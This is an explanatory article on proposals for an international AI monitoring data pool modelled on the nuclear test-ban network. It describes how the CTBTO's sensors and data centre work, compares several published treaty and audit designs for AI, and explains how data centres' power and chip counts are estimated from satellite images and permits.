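# A shared international monitoring data system for AI, modelled on the nuclear test-ban network

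## How the nuclear test-ban monitoring system works

A shared international monitoring data system for AI would let states pool information about advanced artificial intelligence and give every member the same access to it. Researchers in arms control and AI governance have proposed modelling it on the network that monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (the test-ban treaty). That network has sent analyses to states every day since 1999. No shared system of this kind exists for AI. Other fields offer partial precedents, and AI companies report to individual governments under some schemes, but no common international store of AI data (a "monitoring pool") brings these reports together.

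The test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size in any environment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, formally still a preparatory commission, runs the monitoring. Its sensors form the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries when complete. The system's design grew out of two decades of work by an international group of seismologists. The CTBTO's International Data Centre (IDC) analyses the sensor data and sends both the data and the analyses to member states. Each state can set up a National Data Centre to receive and study them.

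According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. It cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of them have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, the CTBTO operates the monitoring network provisionally, and no state can request an inspection.

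### From the explosion to Vienna

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the rock, as an earthquake does, and within minutes they reach instruments on other continents. The tester can weaken the waves, for example by firing the device in a large cavity, but cannot eliminate them.

Two groups of seismic stations record underground explosions. Under the treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023), 50 primary stations send data continuously to the IDC in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations provide recordings when the IDC requests them. Three other technologies monitor for explosions under water and in the air, and sometimes add evidence of an underground one. The table compares the planned number of stations with the number certified by the end of 2025, as reported in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

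| Technology | What the stations pick up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Waves in the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | Waves in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, noble gases | 80 | 73 |
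| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Another eight stations stood ready but uncertified. The remaining 16 of the 337 facilities are laboratories, which examine samples from the radionuclide stations.

The recordings travel to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, land and broadband links, purpose-built for the CTBTO. The network also carries the results back to states, and in 2025 it moved about 36 gigabytes a day. The CTBTO aims to keep it available 99.5 percent of the time but reached 96.6 percent that year, which it attributes mostly to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. The data carry a digital signature so that recipients can check that nobody has altered them since they left the station.

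### Automatic lists, then analysts

Within minutes of receiving data, software at the International Data Centre (IDC) searches each station's recording separately for signals and records each signal's arrival time, strength, frequency, direction and probable path. Another program then compares signals from the whole network. If the arrival times at several stations fit a single starting point, the program records an event with its place and time.

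The software produces three event lists before any person intervenes, using more data each time. Standard Event List 1 uses data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, as CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains. The software then requests recordings from selected auxiliary seismic stations and adds them, along with infrasound data, to produce List 2. List 3 adds data that arrived late.

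Published accounts differ on how quickly the IDC produces these lists. Qorbani, in a conference poster on the IDC's bulletins, says List 1 comes out about one hour behind real time. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* gives four hours for List 2 and six for List 3, counted from the first recording. CTBTO's *Data processing international data centre* gives two, six and twelve hours for the three lists. On any of these schedules, a state has a first location for the explosion on the day it happens.

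Analysts then review and correct List 3 and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. This is scheduled to take two days once the treaty enters into force, but according to CTBTO it currently takes four to six. Qorbani counts 760,000 events in the reviewed bulletins over 25 years, or about 83 a day. Analysts examined another 185,000 that did not meet the criteria for inclusion.

The IDC needs the consent of the states that rely on this process before changing it. In 2025 the signatories' technical working group agreed that a new program, NET-VISA, should produce the event list from which analysts start, after experts from member states had reviewed six presentations on the plan. NET-VISA uses machine learning and Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals.

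After the bulletin comes a screening step, again automatic. The IDC applies standard criteria to each event in order to set aside those that look like natural phenomena or like human activity other than a nuclear explosion. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, of the IDC, give the expected division on the basis of 25 years of bulletins:

- The criteria screen out 32 percent of events as natural or non-nuclear.
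- They do not apply to 35 percent, which fall below magnitude 3.5.
- For 19 percent there are not enough data.
- The remaining 14 percent go through the test and are not screened out.

An event's place in the last group is weak evidence that it was a nuclear test, because almost all events there are something else that the criteria could not rule out. At the average rate of the past 25 years, the group would receive about a dozen events a day, while the world has seen fewer than twelve nuclear tests in three decades, according to the count that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, gave to the UN General Assembly in 2026. Because of the magnitude limit, the standard screening does not cover very small explosions, so a state that worries about one has to examine the signals itself.

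Seismic waves alone cannot establish that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast produces similar ones. The direct evidence comes from radioactive gases, especially xenon, which can leak from an underground site. Wind may carry these gases to a radionuclide station days later, and models of atmospheric movement then help analysts trace them back to the region of release. This is difficult because other sources keep a changing background of radioactive xenon in the atmosphere, which the CTBTO has been measuring in a dedicated project since 2008. If nothing leaks, the radionuclide stations cannot provide this evidence.

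### What a member state receives

The IDC gives states its standard products free of charge. They include lists of all detected signals, event lists and bulletins with margins of uncertainty, the screened bulletin, and summaries of the network's performance. States can also have the raw recordings. A state that distrusts the standard screening criteria can give the IDC its own, and the IDC will run them automatically and return the results to that state. It will also install a state's own software on request. If a state asks the IDC's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, the treaty treats the result as that state's product, but every other member may see it.

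A government without seismologists can make little use of all this. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) describes the help desk, software, equipment, workshops and training courses that the organisation offers in response. In 2022 CTBTO added a programme, described in its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, that helps signatories open a secure account, designate a National Data Centre, install the equipment and train the staff. Courses in 2024 taught participants from countries such as Bolivia, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Yemen to retrieve and analyse the recordings themselves.

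By the end of 2025, the programme had helped 17 states establish or re-establish a National Data Centre, and 19 states had received equipment. Around 560 people, including station operators, took part in training events that year. These figures measure the support delivered, not whether the new centres use the data. CTBTO is still studying their use of it, partly through interviews with their staff.

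The IDC does not identify the explosion as a nuclear test. The Protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. A National Data Centre may combine the IDC's bulletin with recordings from local stations. The treaty also expressly allows its government to use national technical means, the state's own remote surveillance such as satellites and signals intelligence, as long as it respects international law. Two governments can therefore reach different conclusions from the same IDC data.

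### From suspicion to inspection

A government that suspects another state of carrying out a test should first try to clear the matter up. It can ask that state directly, and the state has 48 hours to reply. It can also send the question through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states that will be formed when the treaty enters into force.

It can also request an on-site inspection, with or without that first step. The request may be based on IMS data, national technical means or both. The CTBTO's Director-General informs the accused state of the request within six hours and all other members within 24. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and approval takes at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council approves, inspectors arrive within six days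 of the request.

The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, or 50 kilometres in any direction. The inspectors have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70, and they need a separate majority vote to drill. The inspected state can close off sensitive places unrelated to the inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. A state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay the costs and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections.

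The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether a violation took place. The conference of all member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures, or take the case to the United Nations. None of these procedures has ever been used in a real case. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko, Floyd described a 2026 rehearsal in Namibia in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries acted out an inspection, with planted evidence and teams playing the accusing and accused states.

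### The record on North Korea

North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of the network's stations. It announced six nuclear tests, one each in 2006, 2009, 2013 and 2017 and two in 2016. The network detected all six, and the CTBTO briefed its members promptly after each. Mayhew and Höfter note in *Navigating the CTBTO* that the preparatory commission can also convene emergency meetings at short notice after a test, with data and analysis from the secretariat.

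This is good evidence that the network works against a state that gives it no help, but weaker evidence that it can detect concealed tests. All six tests took place at one known site, the government announced them, and they were large enough for university seismologists to detect too, often publishing before the CTBTO could brief anyone. They therefore do not show how the network would perform against a small, muffled explosion at an unexpected site. States do quarrel about such cases. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

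### Features that an AI version might copy

The designers of an AI system could borrow any of the following features, and each has a cost or a condition attached.

- Physics produces the signal, whether or not the tester cooperates. The rest of the system depends on this more than on anything else, since the first evidence of a test does not have to come from the state that carried it out.

- The treaty fixes the sensors. An annex lists every station by location and by the state responsible for it, so nobody can surround a particular country with extra instruments after the fact. The price is rigidity. Adding a new technology, such as satellite monitoring, takes a formal amendment, and a single vote against is enough to defeat it. Minor changes, such as moving a station, follow an easier procedure.

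- States own and operate the stations on their territory, but they do so to common technical standards, and the CTBTO's staff may enter to check the equipment. For most stations the organisation pays the running costs. For auxiliary seismic stations the host pays, and CTBTO reports that this has proved a significant challenge in developing countries. The legal side is also uneven: of the 89 host states, 50 have signed a facility agreement, and 42 of those agreements are in force.

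- Authentication protects the data. It is essential here because the people who look after a station may work for the very government that has something to hide. A signature exposes later tampering, although it cannot vouch for a sensor that someone has interfered with beforehand.

- All members have equal access. They pay according to the United Nations scale, so that rich countries carry most of a budget that stood at about $139 million in 2025, yet the smallest contributor has a right to the same raw data as the largest.

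- The data centre gives no verdict. Its staff never have to accuse a government that helps to fund them, and a state that dislikes a conclusion cannot blame the IDC for it. When members disagree, however, there is no neutral ruling to settle the matter.

- Inspection is a separate, political step. No reading on any instrument sets it off. A government has to put its name to the request, and other governments have to vote for it.

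### The data that an AI version would collect

The proposals for AI use some technical terms. Compute is the processing power that developers use to build or run AI systems. It is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on the kind of number computers use to represent fractions. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two.

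An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Actual training runs fall short of full speed, so this figure is an upper limit. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, and for how long, can calculate the largest training run the developer could have completed.

Three streams of data are under discussion for a monitoring pool. Compute data would record how many chips there are, who holds them and where. Training-run data would record who carried out runs above an agreed size, when, and with how many FLOP. Incident data would cover events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. The buildings of large data centres are visible from outside, but a training run inside one is much harder to detect, and an incident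 may leave no trace beyond the company's own logs. Much of the pool's data would therefore come from companies reporting on themselves.

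## Published designs for an international AI monitoring body

Researchers have published several designs for an international body that would collect data on AI, and one group has drafted a treaty. No government has adopted any of them. The designs differ in what data the body would collect, who would supply it, which governments would see it, whether the body itself would decide if someone had broken the rules, and what would happen after a violation. Narrower proposals would each provide one part of such a system, such as a jointly governed secretariat for confidential data or a registry of AI incidents.

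### A network with automatic triggers

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes a new treaty organisation for AI, and of the published designs it borrows most openly from the test-ban system. Its technical layout draws on the CTBTO, with continuous monitoring first and inspectors sent afterwards. Its institutions draw on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, mainly because of the way the OPCW involves industry. The design came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

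A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect electricity-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and voluntarily shared telemetry (readings that equipment sends automatically). Presumably grid operators and customs authorities would supply the first two, and companies the rest. Unlike the test-ban network's International Monitoring System, which generates data with its own certified sensors, the AI network would depend on organisations handing over data they hold for other purposes.

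The second layer is inspections. Inspectors could visit at a member state's request, on a routine schedule for the most important facilities, or after an anomaly in the data. An anomaly would trigger a visit automatically, so no government would need to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the automatic trigger because states rarely use their right to a challenge inspection (a visit to a site that one state suspects) when a great power backs the suspected state. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, a government has to request an inspection and the Council has to approve it.

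An automatic trigger removes a political obstacle, but it also removes the human judgement that filters out false alarms. A data centre that suddenly draws more power may have started a large training run, or it may have gained customers. The test-ban network's screening fails to rule out a dozen or so events a day, and if each one set off an inspection, a team would have to leave Vienna every two hours. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the triggers still need to be calibrated. They also call for multilateral information sharing, but do not specify which governments would see the raw data or who would decide after an inspection whether a state had violated the treaty.

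One argument for an international inspectorate is based on a database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, appear in 47.4 percent of multilateral cases and 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The proposed explanation is that two countries can manage mutual inspections but a hundred cannot easily coordinate them, and that a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

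The explanation is plausible, but the numbers give it limited support. The percentages match 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, which add up to the 99. If those are the counts, the tenfold difference depends on three bilateral cases, and two more such cases would have reduced it to less than sixfold. The cases are also not independent, because each treaty contributes three mechanisms on average and the same negotiators chose them together. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms have no institutional inspectors. The database records how often states agreed to an arrangement, not how well it worked.

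Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three weaknesses in their own comparison. First, sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, so an inspector mainly needs to establish whether it is present. A cluster of AI chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, so an inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Second, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 procedures still largely fit, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so procedures for AI inspectors would need constant revision.

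### A register for two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) gives a much more detailed design, in the form of a draft treaty set out article by article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes the early creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, threatens human extinction. The monitoring they propose is therefore meant to support a ban, as the CTBTO's is.

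The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than leading models used at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller ones would need none. Developers would have to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in.

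The draft also requires states to register their chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Monitoring would begin at the factories so that inspectors could follow new chips to a declared facility.

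The figure of 16 follows from the FLOP limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision number format that developers use for training. At half their top speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An owner of 16 unregistered chips could therefore reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, but would need an impractical two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

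This margin would shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given AI capability threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, a step they acknowledge is controversial. The test-ban network offers no model for such restrictions, because published research does not make nuclear explosions quieter each year.

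All the declarations and monitoring results would go to a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. It would have to give "all information it receives or generates" to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding anything. Other members would not be entitled to this. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China alone, may show sensitive information to members it invites to its discussions, and it would provide "appropriate information" to a member that raises a concern about another. Because the clause on full access names the two countries rather than the Council's members, a third state that joined the Council would not automatically gain the same access.

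The reasoning is that neither power would trust a secretariat's summary, and each would insist on having its own analysts check the other. Smaller countries with registered clusters would send both governments a new inventory every three months but would get no comparable view of theirs. The test-ban system gives all members equal access to its data.

The Council would also decide whether a state had broken the agreement. A state facing a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. After finding a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", in which members would directly interfere with a dangerous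 project.

These decisions require consensus, and the article on the Council makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the test-ban treaty, an accused state has at most one vote among 51. The draft is therefore strongest against countries outside the Council. For China and the United States, it would rely on each country's intelligence agencies to monitor the other, supported by a rule against interfering with national technical means and by asylum for whistleblowers.

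The two designs rely on conflicting accounts of past treaties for the rule against interfering with national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses containing this rule, all in bilateral treaties, and concluded that such a clause would be new in a multilateral treaty. Scher and colleagues point to similar language in Article IV of the test-ban treaty, which is multilateral. The database behind the count of ten may omit the Article IV clause or classify it differently.

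They also disagree about voluntary data. Voluntary telemetry is one of the four streams in the Uppsala network. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration could not provide enough assurance, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their objection concerns a ban in which one hidden project could be decisive. Voluntary data could still be useful for more modest aims, such as showing governments roughly how fast computing capacity is growing.

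Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that governments could misuse the powers it gives them. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

### Reports and audits through national institutions

Three other designs start from existing companies, regulators and testing institutes. The simplest appears in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board consists of independent scientists, and the brief carries a notice that it does not represent the UN's position.

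In the brief's reporting model, a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company providing the computing power would check for this notice before granting access. Airlines and banks already make similar checks of passenger lists and customers' identities. The requirement would at first cover only large training runs. It could later grow into a licensing system in which providers would sell large amounts of computing power only to certified developers from participating countries.

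The advantage is that a dishonest developer would also have to deceive a second company. This does not hold when the developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, because the same company would file the notice and check it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Technical checks on the hardware might help, but expert opinion ranges from thinking they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking they are impossible.

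The choice between the two recipients determines whether the model would produce a monitoring pool. An international body could compile the notices for all its members, but if they went to the developer's own government, other states would see only what that government chose to pass on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board hopes for a common, trusted source of information about AI, which points towards the first option, but the brief leaves the choice open. It also does not set a threshold or specify who would draw conclusions from the notices.

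*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the monitoring bodies far more power. Developers working above a set compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, but work above the threshold could otherwise continue.

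Researchers disagree widely on the compute threshold, which determines how many developers would come under the system. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 running at its top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second would reach the lower figure in less than six days and the higher one in more than 150 years. A low threshold would therefore cover many university groups, while a high one would cover only companies with large clusters.

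A system built on audits would also share different information from the test-ban network. The most thorough tests require access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that an institute might be able to run such tests only on models developed in its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to recognise its results. In that case, countries would share findings but not the evidence behind them, whereas the International Data Centre circulates the evidence and leaves each government to reach its own finding.

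The findings would also be hard to defend. The UK's institute has said that tests of this kind cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Righetti that failing a test for a dangerous capability suggests a model is safe in that respect, but passing one does not establish that it is dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to a beginner who wants to build a weapon. Others would require developers to give positive evidence of safety, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet provide it in full. Until the tests improve, a company or government ordered to pause could reasonably dispute the order.

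Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has a slower route in mind. The International AI Agency that he proposes would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy. It would develop in five phases:

1. National safety institutes test the next generation of leading models.
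2. The institutes set up ways of sharing data and testing together.
3. Governments agree on common standards at international AI summits.
4. Monitoring of compliance begins.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres on a trial basis.

Early on, institutes would share only modest information, perhaps the date a company plans to begin training. Monitoring in the fourth phase would start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and whether those policies matched the law and the findings of independent testers. Experimental remote monitoring of chips would follow. Belfield contrasts this agency, which would monitor individual companies and computing clusters, with an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole countries.

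A Secure Chips Agreement would back the agency by letting a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's system of regulation. This penalty would work best against importers, and much less well against a state that designs or makes the chips itself.

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons, and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that the tests should produce evidence on which governments can agree, and that although a finished model is intangible, the process of training it is not. He projects that a training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear product.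 His case depends on the largest models continuing to need enormous concentrated computing power, and he accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or could spread training over many sites.

### The nuclear record behind the comparison

Before any of these designs appeared, Baker (2023) examined how well nuclear verification has worked and what it implies for AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He divided the agreements into three groups: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failure. However, few states have seriously tried to cheat under these systems, and Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a failure that had been kept secret.

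Weaker systems did fail, and the best-known failure is relevant to any register of AI chips. The IAEA's original safeguards checked the nuclear material that states declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while those safeguards were in force, and some of Iraq's secret work took place next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. Governments learned how close Iraq had come to a weapon only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators of the safeguards had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any hidden facility.

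Many states have since accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors investigate undeclared places. The IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look, and governments share these voluntarily and inconsistently. The test-ban network can detect an explosion in a country that has declared nothing. A chip register, like the original safeguards, would cover only what its members choose to list, unless the system could also find unlisted chips. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

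Baker describes the test-ban network and how it distributes raw and analysed data to member states, but he does not base his lessons for AI on it. He recommends building mechanisms into AI chips, such as a log of the chip's activity that reveals tampering, and using inspections to check that they are present and intact. This is much closer to the IAEA's method than to the CTBTO's. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those negotiators overcame in the nuclear case. By his rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as the IAEA's or less, provided the rules covered only very large computations in data centres. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

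Baker's optimism has two conditions. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing companies' or governments' secrets. States would also have to set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly once they wanted to. Baker bases the second condition on nuclear history, in which each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. He also warned in 2023 that governments gave AI security fairly low priority and would probably accept less cost and intrusion than they had for nuclear weapons.

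The table compares the five designs with four features of the test-ban system. "Open" means that the design does not settle the point.

| Design | Evidence that does not depend on the monitored party | Same data for every member | Data centre gives no verdict | Inspection only after a request and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Partly copied: grid and export data | Open | Open | Dropped: anomalies can trigger a visit automatically |
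| Scher and colleagues | Partly copied: intelligence alongside state registers | Dropped: full access for the United States and China only | Dropped: the secretariat can halt training runs | Partly copied: the United States and China must both agree |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Dropped: developers' notices, which compute providers check | Open | Open | Open |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Dropped: audits of developers | Institutes oversee the audits | Dropped: institutes can pause development | Dropped: audits are compulsory above the threshold |
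| Belfield | Dropped: company documents, later remote checks on chips | Institutes exchange data | Dropped: the agency certifies national regulation | Dropped: audits of the largest data centres |

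## What can be observed from outside a data centre

Belfield argues that training an AI model is a physical process, even though the finished model is intangible. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and thousands of them need a large building, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment. From these signs, outsiders can usually confirm that a large computing facility exists and roughly estimate how many AI chips it holds, but they learn little about what the chips are doing unless someone can install a meter at the site.

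### Finding the building

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI, which publishes research and data on AI, explains in its *Methodology* how it tells them apart. Its analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put up a roof. Counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

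Such images can correct company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025 at Colossus, a data centre that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, when the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

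In both cases the observers already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases before turning to the images. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and found them by searching the county for freshly cleared land. This method works best in countries where journalists and local authorities publish such leads, and most of the sites in the catalogue are American.

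*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check.

Satellites struggle to tell an AI data centre from one that stores photographs or runs websites, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Heat may help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data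 centres as a topic for future research, so its error rate is still unknown.

Ordinary images sometimes reveal activity too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an opening date for each building at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The evidence includes coloured blurs on the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans were turning, and water vapour above the towers.

### From cooling equipment to chips

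Cooling equipment also gives the best outside estimate of how much power a site can use. Epoch AI makes the estimate in three steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count its fans and measure its size. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these into the heat that one unit can remove.
2. They multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the power of the computing equipment, or IT power.
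3. They multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, to get the power of the whole facility.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. At other sites, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those based on other evidence, such as the number of chips. This agreement somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI puts the model's general error at a factor of 1.4 or less in 80 percent of cases.

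Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an impossible figure for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the estimates for Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

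Construction permits provide a check on estimates of a data centre's power capacity. Backup generators pollute, so American companies need an air-quality permit for them, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Many companies install enough backup to power the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many countries do not publish their permits.

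Utilities have the most direct figures on a data centre's electricity supply. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that it was supplying Colossus with 150 MW and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. But utilities' figures leave out power that a site generates for itself, and a foreign government can get them only if someone publishes or shares them. Average consumption is also lower than capacity, typically 60 to 80 percent of it for large AI data centres, according to Epoch AI.

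With these methods, Epoch AI has built a public catalogue of 99 AI data centres with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. The facilities' total power draw could reach 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. As of 3 December 2026, the catalogue covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Many of the omissions are deliberate, since the analysts concentrate on the largest sites and mostly exclude those that opened before 2024. A government with more analysts and better satellites could therefore find more, but nobody can say how much more.

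Other trackers using similar methods reach different results. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compares Epoch AI's catalogue with that of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Epoch AI projected that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Power alone still does not show a site's computing capacity, because some chips do far more work per watt than others. By the catalogue's figures, Colossus 2, the largest site, has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. The Huawei site has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. A 140 MW building could therefore contain 67,000 H100-equivalents or 166,000, depending on the chips. The analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Images taken before the roof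 goes on can help, because the foundations may show where the rows of equipment will stand.

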